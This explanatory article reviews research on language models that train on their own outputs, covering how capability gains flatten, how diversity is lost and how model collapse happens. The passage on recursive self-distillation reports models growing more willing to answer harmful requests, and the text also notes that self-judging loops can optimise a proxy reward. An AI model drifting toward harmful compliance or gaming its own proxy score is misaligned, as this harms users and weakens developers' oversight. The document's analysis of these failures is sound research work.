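# How alignment and capability change across successive rounds of language model self-improvement

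## What is a round of self-improvement, and what is measured between rounds?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. For most of the technology's history, people wrote the text, checked the answers and expressed the preferences used for training. In self-improvement, the model supplies some or all of this material. It writes answers, and those judged good enough become training data for the next version, which then repeats the process.

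Developers want self-improvement partly because human labour is slow and expensive. Human feedback may also stop carrying useful information once a model matches the people who give it, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. The worry is that mistakes can feed back into training as easily as gains can. So researchers who run these loops need to watch both capability and alignment, which may not change together. Capability is what the model can do, such as solving equations or writing working code. Alignment is whether it behaves as people want, for instance by telling the truth, declining to help with crimes and keeping to the limits that users set.

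### The loop in its simplest form

The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, is the natural place to start. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They had thousands of questions with known answers but almost no examples of the reasoning that leads to those answers. Their procedure goes like this:

1. Generate: the model receives each question, along with about ten worked examples, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
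2. Judge: a program compares the answer with the known one.
3. Select: reasoning that ended in the right answer stays, and the rest goes.
4. Update: the researchers train the model on what is left.
5. Repeat with the new model, until accuracy stops rising.

A round is one pass through these steps. Self-training is updating a model's weights on its own outputs. The comparison in step 2 is an external check because the judgement comes from outside the model.

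In step 4 of each round, Zelikman and colleagues trained the original GPT-J on the newest data, so errors could pass from one round to the next only through that data. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, instead trained the latest model further in each round, so changes in the weights could also accumulate. This difference matters for drift, a change in behaviour away from the starting model that builds up over rounds.

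Without hints, STaR also stops improving when the model solves no new problems, because the problems it gets wrong contribute nothing to training. For each missed problem, STaR therefore puts the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, has the model write reasoning that leads to it, and then deletes the hint from the training example, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with only the worked examples. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. Training GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0%, and GPT-3, a model about thirty times larger, reached 73.0% with the same training. STaR helped much less on grade-school word problems (the GSM8K benchmark), where accuracy reached 10.7% after dozens of rounds. These results are from 2022, and GPT-J was a weak model.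 Two years later, in Wu and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B, which is not much bigger, scored 66.4% on GSM8K before training on any of its own answers.

The check covers only the final answer, and a blind guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. The training data can therefore include bad reasoning that happened to reach a correct answer. Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied answers in the hope of solving more problems, but this produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the models trained on them performed worse.

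### Two rounds on a hundred problems

In an invented example, a model attempts 100 mathematics problems, four times each. It gets 20 problems right every time, 30 right twice, 20 right once, and 30 never, for a total of 160 right answers out of 400, spread over 70 problems. The developers keep those 160 answers and train on them. The new model produces 216 right answers, and the developers train on those and test once more.

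| Model | Right answers (of 400) | pass@1 | Problems solved at least once | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 160 | 40% | 70 | 70% |
| After round 1 | 216 | 54% | 66 | 66% |
| After round 2 | 240 | 60% | 64 | 64% |

Here pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then for that problem

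$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. The invented model improved by one measure and got worse by the other. It became more dependable on problems it could already solve some of the time, and it lost six problems that it used to solve now and then. (A real study would also test on problems that it had kept out of training.)

When there is no answer key, developers can use a majority vote among the model's own answers instead. Zelikman and colleagues suggested this, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, credits Huang and colleagues (2022) with using it. For example, we can suppose that the right answer wins the vote on the 50 problems the starting model solved at least twice. We can also suppose that the three wrong answers agree on 12 of the problems it solved once, that all four attempts give the same wrong answer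 on 8 it never solved, and that no two answers match on the rest. The vote then lets through 140 right answers and 68 wrong ones, so about a third of the training data is wrong, and the developers could not tell this from the votes alone.

A second substitute is self-judging, in which the model scores its own outputs. This extends the loop to essays and advice, which have no answer key. But the loop then optimises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want, and mistakes the model can't recognise don't lower that score. The same survey warns that a model acting as both writer and judge may amplify its own biases.

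The hint differs from both because it uses the answer key as an input. Suppose hints let the starting model reason its way to the right answer on 18 of its 30 hopeless problems. The training data then grows to 178 answers on 88 problems. All 178 reach the right final answer, but the model had already seen that answer when it wrote the reasoning for 18 of them.

*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) arranges feedback along a similar spectrum, from no feedback, through the results of running the model's code and judgments from a model, to knowing whether the answer is correct. It treats the last of these as a rough upper bound on what repeated refinement can achieve, because the right answer is often unavailable or too expensive to establish. Results from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, may therefore overstate how well these loops work in general.

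### How the update step changed between 2022 and 2026

STaR used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts by adjusting its weights to make those texts more probable. Wrong answers were left out of the examples, so the model was not trained directly against them.

Preference optimisation also uses the wrong answers. Each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the version most of these studies use, does this without first training a separate model to score answers. Wu and colleagues used an answer key to pair right answers with wrong ones. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model scored its own answers. Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and rated each one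 three times from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average ratings formed a pair, unless they tied. GPT-4, used as an evaluator, preferred each new model to the one before. The loop also relied on outside inputs: 3,200 human-written examples to start with, 1,630 examples of judging that the researchers had filtered against human rankings, and a separate, fixed model that wrote the new prompts.

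In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, a program returns a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and training raises the average reward. STaR is similar. It discards wrong answers, and Zelikman and colleagues showed that the reinforcement learning objective has the same effect, since a reward of zero cancels their contribution. As shortcuts, STaR also takes only the model's top answer to each question and makes several updates on the same batch of data.

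*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the human-written problems, by having one model both set and solve programming puzzles. In the simplest kind of puzzle, the model writes a short program and an input, Python runs the program to find the true output, and the model then has to predict that output. The setter gets no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so a puzzle solved one time in four gives a reward of 0.75. Training uses no human-written answers either, but running the code still provides an external check.

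Self-distillation can omit the check. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a stronger teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a hint, an instruction or feedback on an earlier attempt, and the student learns to match the teacher's output without that information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) traces the idea to Snell and colleagues (2022). *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) describes two advantages of the method. The student gets a training signal on every token, whereas a reward gives one number for a whole answer, and no stronger model is needed.

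Matching probabilities requires a measure of mismatch, and the usual one is the KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible next tokens $x$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two models is zero when their output probabilities are identical and grows as those probabilities differ more. Suppose one model starts its reply to a request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while another uses each half the time. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.37 (using natural logarithms), but the divergence of the second from the first is 0.51, so the order matters. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) uses both orders. In its "on-policy" variant, the student writes the text, and training reduces the divergence of the student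 from the teacher on that text. In its "off-policy" variant, the teacher writes the text, and training reduces the divergence of the teacher from the student.

Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how much a later model differs from an earlier one. It measures only the size of the difference. A large value may come from improvement at mathematics, and the average over ordinary text can be small even when the model's behavior has completely reversed on the rare prompts that ask for something dangerous.

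A student can move towards a teacher with higher average reward and still fail to improve. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves this for a broad family of on-policy self-distillation objectives. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied recursive self-distillation, in which each updated student becomes the next teacher, and found that models could become more willing to answer harmful requests even when the extra text in the teacher's prompt was harmless.

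### Loops that leave the weights alone

A model often works inside a larger program that stores its notes, gives it tools and decides what goes into each prompt. Researchers call the model and program together an agent, and they call the agent self-evolving when it changes its own parts based on experience. The model's weights are only one of those parts. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in a way that applies to any of them: the system proposes a change to itself, collects feedback on the change, and either keeps or rejects it. The change might be a new line in the instructions, an entry in memory or a rewrite of the program's code. ReasoningBank, one of the systems the paper reviews, also relies on self-judging but involves no training. The agent distils strategies from past attempts and stores them for later, and a model decides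 which attempts succeeded.

In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) regard changes outside the weights as faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights, which are costly and affect everything the model does. An engineer can delete a bad memory entry, but can't undo a bad change to the weights by deleting a single number.

### Capability and alignment as numbers

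Studies mostly measure capability as accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. They usually report pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, which matches what a user who asks once will get. Pass@1 doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound, how many different solutions the model can find, or whether the skill carries over to problems unlike the training set. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, can be inflated by lucky guesses. On five-option questions, a model that guesses at random has a pass@10 of 89%. A correct answer among fifty attempts is also of little use to someone who can't tell which one is correct.

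The most common measure of alignment is the share of harmful requests that a model declines (the refusal rate) or answers (the compliance rate). Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, using a small language model to label each response as a refusal or an answer. These labels don't distinguish detailed instructions from vague answers. Their other test, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts and instead grades the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 1, though the grader is also a language model and can be wrong. A model that refused everything would do well on both benchmarks, so a refusal rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests. Gibberish is neither a refusal nor help, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded models whose output had degenerated.

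Truthfulness is harder to measure. A study can ask questions with settled answers, or split a long response into separate claims and check each against a reference. Either way, the score depends heavily on how "I don't know" is treated. A model can improve its score by declining to answer if only false statements count, or by guessing if only correct ones do. To measure obedience to stated constraints, a study can set a rule that a program can check, such as a word limit or a file that the agent must not touch, and count the runs that respect it. This count doesn't show how serious each breach was, and it leaves out limits that users would take for granted and never write down.

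Papers also differ in which round they report. Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result. Wu and colleagues plot every round but compare methods at each one's peak. Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the point in training with the highest combined score on their two safety benchmarks, where a higher score means more harm. These choices are all defensible, but readers can't tell from a peak where the loop would end up if it kept running.

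### What "twenty rounds" can mean

The term "self-improvement" is used both for prompting a model to revise its answer repeatedly, which leaves the model unchanged, and for retraining a model on its own outputs, which produces a new model each round. Yang and colleagues include the refinement of answers without any change to the weights in their account of a self-improving system. Ren and colleagues count only lasting changes, which excludes temporary state that vanishes when a task is done. Wu and colleagues treat retraining and repeated prompting separately, which is safer because evidence that revision makes an answer better or worse doesn't show what retraining does to a model.

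Even among loops that retrain the model, the size of a round varies widely. A round of STaR on CommonsenseQA meant attempting 9,741 questions and then fine-tuning the original GPT-J on the successful attempts. For Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an iteration is one prompt, one response and one small weight update, so twenty iterations make a single pass through their twenty harmful training prompts. Yuan and colleagues report three iterations, but the first was supervised fine-tuning on the seed examples, and only the other two used preference pairs that the model had scored itself.

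## How far does capability rise, and why do the gains flatten?

A model trained on a random sample of its own answers would mostly learn to give the same answers, right and wrong in the same proportions. Selecting which answers to train on can make the next model better than the last. How far capability can rise over repeated rounds therefore depends heavily on how well the judge that selects the answers separates right ones from wrong ones, and on whether it still can after training changes which wrong answers the model gives.

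### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put a number on this. They take the answers a model gives to a problem and weight each by the judge's score. In the simplest case an accepted answer gets a weight of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. The generation-verification gap is the average quality after the weighting minus the average quality before it:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w_g]\big)-J(f).$$

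Here $f$ is the model that writes answers, $g$ is the model that judges them, $J$ is their average quality (for mathematics, the share that are correct), and $f[w_g]$ denotes $f$'s answers weighted by $g$'s scores. In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on every problem, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 54/70, or 77%, so the gap between the accepted answers and the model's average is 17 points. If training copies the accepted answers perfectly, the next model is right 77% of the time.

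Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the rate at which the judge accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, here 90/40 = 2.25. If those rates held, a second round would raise the share of right answers to 88%, and a third would raise it to 94%. But if the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers in the second round, the ratio drops to 1.125 and the share reaches only 79%.

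This can happen even if the judge doesn't get worse, because training removes the mistakes the judge can catch and leaves mostly those it misses. In the extreme case, where the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, one round of perfect training removes every answer it would reject, so the gap in the second round is zero.

### Two or three rounds on Qwen-1.5

Song and colleagues tested this on four sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen-1.5 models, using the GSM8K word problems. They chose base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so that earlier fine-tuning would not affect the results. Each model wrote solutions to the problems, then judged each solution by writing a short justification and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The researchers trained the model on the solutions it had judged correct and repeated the process.

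| Qwen-1.5 size | Accuracy at the start | Gap at the start (points) | Relative gap at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.2% | 4.1 | 14.1% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.8 | 7.8% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 3.1 | 15.3% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 3.6 | 21.8% |

The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every model size. Bigger models started from higher accuracy but did not keep improving for longer. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the gap took four rounds to close. It was nearly gone after one round when the 7B model judged by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", with no written justification.

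Larger models did have a larger relative gap, which is the improvement on each problem divided by the room left for improvement, averaged over problems. When the judge gave scores from 1 to 10 and the cutoff was 8, the relative gap rose steadily with size, from 5.5% at 7B to 15.0% at 72B. So a larger model can fix a larger share of its remaining mistakes by judging itself, but its gains seem to run out after about the same number of rounds as a smaller model's.

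Some of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. After the first round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than their starting accuracy plus their gap, which filtering alone can't explain. Song and colleagues traced the extra points to the models learning to put the final answer where the grading program checks for it. Researchers who compared only the scores before and after training would count this as self-improvement.

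They also tracked pass@k for the 7B model. Over the rounds it rose for small k and fell for large k, as in the invented example of the hundred problems. To find out why, the researchers replaced the judge. Pass@k at large k no longer fell when they used the answer key, but it still fell when they used Qwen-1.5 72B as the judge. They attribute this to the judge accepting a common wrong answer on some problems, so that training on that answer crowds out the rare right ones. A stronger judge still makes this mistake, but on fewer problems.

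Some tasks, such as trivia, have almost no gap, because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. On 3,610 trivia questions, filtering added less than one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the 72B version answered 41% correctly. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but that only helps models that can do the check. Most models couldn't improve on 4-by-4 puzzles, but filtering added 17 points for Qwen-2 72B, which solved 8.8% of attempts without it.

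Very small models may not be able to start the loop. For Qwen-1.5 0.5B, most judging methods gave a gap of zero or less. Song and colleagues put Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B in the same group. This is hard to reconcile with their table, where most gaps for those two models are positive and several exceed two points.

A more capable judge widens the gap, and so does requiring an answer to pass two different tests. For Qwen-1.5 7B, two tests gave gaps of 7.5 and 4.0 points separately and 9.0 points together. Even with these changes, the judge can detect only a limited number of mistakes.

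### Sharpening

One theoretical account of these results is that self-training makes a model more likely to produce answers it was already fairly likely to produce. Huang, Block and colleagues call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025). They treat the model's own probability for an answer as the score that the loop rewards. According to Song and colleagues, Huang's group proved that filtering followed by supervised fine-tuning is optimal under certain coverage conditions, which roughly means that the model must already produce good answers often enough for sampling to find them.

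Suppose a model answers a problem with A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. Weighting each answer by its own probability changes these shares to about 66%, 24% and 11%, and a second round changes them to about 87%, 11% and 2%. If A is right, accuracy has risen from 50% to 87% without the model learning anything about the problem, but if B is right, accuracy has fallen from 30% to 11%. Average accuracy will therefore rise on a benchmark where the model's most common answer is usually right, while the problems where a minority answer was right become harder to solve even with many attempts. Pass@k for Qwen-1.5 7B follows this pattern, although the judge there gave written verdicts and didn't simply score answers by their probability.

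Coverage also sets a practical limit, because a filter can't keep an answer that the model never writes. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem when they measured the gap. With that many attempts, an answer with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 72% chance of appearing at least once. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1%.

A loop that checks answers against an answer key keeps only the correct ones, no matter how often the model produces each answer. If a weak judge were the only reason that gains flatten, loops with a key should keep improving.

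### With an answer key, most of the gain still comes first

In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop on Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. In each round, the model wrote ten solutions to every training problem, and a program discarded those with the wrong final answer. The researchers trained the latest model on 2,000 of the remaining solutions, with at most one per problem. They replaced the data each round, so later models could not improve merely by having more examples. They planned for up to four rounds and tested each model on 500 GSM8K questions that it had not trained on.

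| Round | 2B, pass@1 | 2B, pass@20 | 9B, pass@1 | 9B, pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.9% | 76.0% | 66.4% | 88.4% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% | not run | not run |

The 2B model gained 10.6 points in the first round, then 3.5, 0.9 and 0.7. The 9B model gained 14.7, then 1.2 and 0.1. After round one, pass@20 for the 2B model rose by only one question out of 500. Song and colleagues also saw no drop when they used the answer key.

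The judge can't be causing this flattening, because checking against the answer key rejects every wrong final answer. Many errors also remained to filter out, since the 2B model still failed on more than 40% of single attempts in round four. The loop must have other limits. As in STaR without hints, unsolved problems add nothing to the training data, and practice on training problems carries over only partly to new ones. Wu and colleagues, who also used an answer key, saw accuracy level off after four or five rounds.

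Formatting probably inflates the first-round gain here too, since the grading program required an exact match in the expected format. When Costello and colleagues trained a 2B model on 2,000 unfiltered solutions, its pass@1 still rose from 41.9% to 45.1%, while its pass@20 dropped to 71.6%. So about three of the 10.6 points can be gained without selecting solutions for correctness.

Llama 70B, a larger model, rose from 78.6% to 91.5% in one round with 6,000 examples. Competitive programming proved much harder. On 140 problems from CodeContests, the 2B model rose from 0.90% to 1.14% over four rounds, despite a dip in the first. The 9B model rose from 5.1% to 7.9% over three rounds, with most of the gain in the first.

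### Problems that the model sets for itself

A fixed set of problems becomes less useful for training as the model masters it. In Absolute Zero, the model sets its own programming puzzles and earns more reward for setting ones it solves only some of the time, so the puzzles get harder as it improves. The puzzles involve predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits a set of examples. Zhao and colleagues started the process from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

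The reported average of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's coding and mathematics scores, neither of which came from the puzzles, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable 7B model trained on human-written problems reached 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on code. Models that other groups had trained on curated coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

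A round here is a single training step, with a batch of new puzzles and one update, so the count runs into the hundreds and can't be set against the four rounds of Costello and colleagues. On benchmarks close to the training puzzles, the 3B model seemed to level off, while the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps. Total gains on the outside benchmarks grew with size as well: 5.7 points at 3B, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. This is the best sign in any of these studies that a loop can run for longer when both the problems and the check keep up with the model. (What happens to refusals of harmful requests under this loop is a matter for a later section.)

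R-Zero drops the outside check. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes it as the first ungrounded self-play method, in which a model produces both the questions and the answers. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes problems for another, the solver, and the method treats the solver's majority answer as correct. The paper also proposes a variant that gives the challenger a few human-written examples and trains on problems of medium difficulty.

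Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, re-implemented R-Zero on two small Gemma 4 models. The smaller model, E2B, gained an average of 3.5 points across several benchmarks when it answered directly and 3.2 when it wrote out its reasoning first. The larger model, E4B, gained 0.9 and 1.6 points respectively. The paper reports only the final gains, not the gains from each round. The researchers were testing R-Zero as a rival to their own method, so these results may understate how well R-Zero can perform.

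Their own method also works without an answer key. The model receives only the name of a topic, such as "college mathematics", and writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. It then solves the question again from scratch, and once more after rewording it. The question is kept only if the answer is the same each time. A second filter drops questions to which the model already gives that answer on every attempt. The rest are used for self-distillation, where only the teacher sees the reasoning and answer as a hint.

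Sick and colleagues tested E2B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, after different numbers of rounds. It started at 37.5% when answering directly, then scored 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after both twelve and twenty. The gain averaged about 1.9 points per round over the first three rounds and about 1.2 over the next four. The later decline may be noise, since it is not much larger than the spread between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.8 points), but the 13 rounds after the seventh clearly brought no improvement.

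Seven rounds is more than Song and colleagues got from Qwen-1.5, though each round here used only 285 questions. The gain also depended on how the teacher was updated. The teacher was a running average of the student, moving 5% of the way towards it at each update. When the teacher instead copied the student's latest weights, nearly all of the gain disappeared and the final score was 38.1%. The chosen number of rounds, seven, is also where the score on MMLU itself was highest. A developer with no labelled test would not know when to stop, and Sick and colleagues leave a stopping rule that needs no labels to future work.

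### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether self-training only brings out what the model could already do or can also build abilities that the starting model lacked. Taken literally, the first view is almost impossible to refute, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, including a proof that nobody has found yet. It is more useful to ask whether repeated self-training can reach answers so rare that no realistic amount of sampling from the starting model would have produced them.

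For loops without an outside check, the evidence favours the first view. Before any self-training, the E2B model scored 69.9% on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning first and 37.5% when it answered directly. Training raised the direct score to 47.7%, still well below the original score with reasoning, and raised the score with reasoning only to 71.1%. Training seems to have made some of the model's existing ability available without the reasoning step.

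Sick and colleagues also switched off their filters and replaced three quarters of the teacher's answers with wrong ones. The model still reached 40.8%, about the same as the 40.6% it reached when trained without a hint, so about three points of the improvement did not depend on learning correct answers. They conclude that their method "can only amplify existing knowledge". The evidence from the larger E4B model is less clear. Its accuracy on MMLU with reasoning rose from 76.0% to 80.1%, but sharpening would also raise single-attempt accuracy.

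The evidence for new ability comes mainly from loops with an outside check. In the first round of Costello and colleagues' experiment, the number of questions that the 2B model solved at least once in twenty attempts rose from 380 to 415. If training only reshuffled familiar answers, we might expect that number to stay the same or fall. In Absolute Zero, training on code also improved performance in mathematics, which is hard to explain by memorised puzzle answers. Python also supplies new information, because when the model predicts a program's output wrongly, the reward depends on the true output. Zhao and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules of those games determine who won, just as Python determines whether an output is correct.

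Neither of the two experimental results is decisive. If the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, pass@20 for that problem is 18%. If training raises the rate to 10%, pass@20 becomes 88%. The problem then looks newly solved, even though the starting model could already solve it given a few hundred attempts. Self-training made the 2B model more dependable, but training on GSM8K's human-written solutions did more to widen the set of problems it could solve at all. With 6,000 of those solutions, the model reached only 44.0% on pass@1 but 85.6% on pass@20, compared with 83.2% on pass@20 after four rounds of self-training.

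The gains from Absolute Zero also depend heavily on the starting model. The same procedure raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B by 10.2 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 3.2. This gap would be expected if the procedure mostly draws on skills from earlier training, but it could also appear if the procedure teaches new skills, since a model with better earlier training would learn more from the same problems. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test the trained model on problems that the starting model fails in thousands of attempts and whose answers are too specific to guess. None of these experiments included such a test.

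## What is lost while benchmark scores rise?

Self-training can raise a model's pass@1 while the model gets worse at finding different solutions or at handling problems unlike the ones it was trained on. Wu and colleagues named this pattern self-improvement reversal.

A model can score higher on a benchmark while being able to solve fewer of its problems. Suppose model A solves each problem in 30% of attempts, while model B solves half the problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. B's average accuracy is 45%, compared with 30% for A, but B can solve only half the problems that A can.

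| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 51% | 97% |
| Model B | 45% | 49.5% | 50% |

Model B scores much higher with one attempt per problem, but model A overtakes it with two. B is therefore the better choice for a user who asks once, while A suits a programmer who can ask several times and use a test suite to recognise a right answer. A is also the better starting point for another round of self-training. With ten attempts at each training problem, it would solve about 97% of them at least once, whereas B would keep training on the same half.

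### Three recipes, three models and four benchmarks

Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They first fine-tuned each model on the benchmark's training answers. In every later round, the model wrote 50 answers to each training problem, and the researchers used the answer key to sort them into right and wrong. They then trained the model in one of three ways, by fine-tuning it on its right answers, applying DPO to pairs of right and wrong answers, or alternating between the two.

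This table shows accuracy after the initial fine-tuning and at the peak of the best recipe:

| Benchmark | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4% → 74.1% | 73.4% → 79.9% | 75.4% → 80.5% |
| GSM8K | 41.6% → 53.9% | 61.8% → 72.8% | 66.4% → 73.3% |
| MATH | 5.9% → 8.1% | 11.6% → 17.6% | 15.3% → 18.7% |
| MBPP | 19.0% → 23.6% | 35.2% → 37.0% | 44.2% → 46.4% |

Accuracy rose in all twelve cases, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. Wu and colleagues suggest using one of the recipes with DPO when more than half of the starting model's sampled answers are correct, and plain fine-tuning otherwise. The best method matched that rule in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was Mistral-7B on MATH, where the alternating recipe did best even though only 14% of the samples were correct.

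For Mistral-7B, they then gave the starting model up to 64 attempts at each test problem that it had got wrong and a later model had got right. It solved nearly all of them at least once, so self-training had mostly taught the model to choose right answers it could already produce. Lucky guesses could explain this on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, but much less so on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number.

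The researchers also measured how varied the model's 50 answers to each problem were, by counting distinct word sequences and equations and comparing the answers' meanings. Variety fell on all three measures under all three recipes, among both right and wrong answers. This loss matters if the solutions that disappear would have worked on problems where the favoured one fails, but variety also falls when a model simply stops writing clumsy solutions.

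To test for that kind of harm, Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell with plain fine-tuning and with the alternating recipe. It rose with DPO, but the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened:

$$\text{disparity}=\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1}-\text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

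The disparity alone can't establish their conclusion that DPO improved performance on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. If accuracy rises from 20% to 30% on level 1 and stays at 4% on level 5, the disparity rises from 0.80 to 0.87 even though accuracy hasn't fallen on either level.

Accuracy on unfamiliar problems, here from MATH, rose in a run that trained LLaMA2-70B on GSM8K with the alternating recipe, unlike in the earlier results. Variety still shrank, and GSM8K accuracy fell after the fourth round. The harm to unfamiliar tasks may therefore be limited to smaller models. It may also depend on the training method, because the 70B run trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

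*Phantom Gains* (2026) counts both the problems a model gains and the ones it loses, whereas Wu and colleagues counted only the gains. On one problem set, three rounds of STaR raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 60.6%, but the model had gained 149 problems and lost 106 since the start. With majority-vote fine-tuning, accuracy peaked at 60.5% in the second round and slipped to 59.0% in the third, while the number of lost problems rose from 59 to 88. Turnover was much lower on MATH-500, where the model already scored above 83%. It gained two problems and lost one with STaR.

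### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

When a model trains on its own correct answers, an easy problem that it solves in all ten attempts can supply ten training examples, while a hard problem supplies one or none. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) measures this in models that take images as well as text. The original problems were balanced across difficulty levels, but the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the self-generated data and the hardest almost none. Over the rounds, problems the model always solved took up more of the data, and problems it solved a quarter of the time dropped out. Sampling more answers didn't solve this. After five rounds, a model trained with 16 attempts per problem scored 0.39 points lower than one trained with four.

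The imbalance may also explain why accuracy itself eventually falls in some loops. In *Better, Faster* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B improved and then got worse on medical exam questions over five rounds of STaR, as it did with a similar method, ReST-EM. A variant that gathers more hard examples kept improving, though by less each time. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a related problem in R-Zero, the method in which a model writes its own questions. The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B fell from 49.1 to 42.9 between the third and fifth rounds. With a penalty for repeating old questions and for testing the same skill in new words, the score rose throughout, reaching 52.6. Each paper proposes the variant that did better, so the researchers had less reason to tune the baselines carefully.

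Repeated rounds don't always narrow what a model can solve. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that pass@k generally rose over the first ten rounds when a model revised its answers using feedback from a trained verifier. For large k, it eventually peaked, often later for harder problems. These rounds involved revision rather than retraining, so the results don't contradict Wu and colleagues. They do suggest that detailed feedback can lead a model to answers it would otherwise miss.

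### Model collapse

All of these loops have some way to select or correct answers. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when later models learn from generated text indiscriminately. In the simplest version, researchers train a model on human text, have it write a dataset, train the next model only on that dataset, and repeat the process for several generations.

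Rare content is lost first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts and each model writes 1,000 texts for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If none does, a successor that copies its training data perfectly will never mention the fact. Common content is safe in any one round, but its share drifts by chance from round to round, and nothing corrects the drift. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this idealised case the process eventually reaches a single repeated output. They call the loss of rare content early collapse, and the later stage, when the output barely resembles the original data, late collapse.

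Real models add two more kinds of error. A network may be unable to represent its training data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best fit even when one exists. The next generation is then trained on output that contains these errors too.

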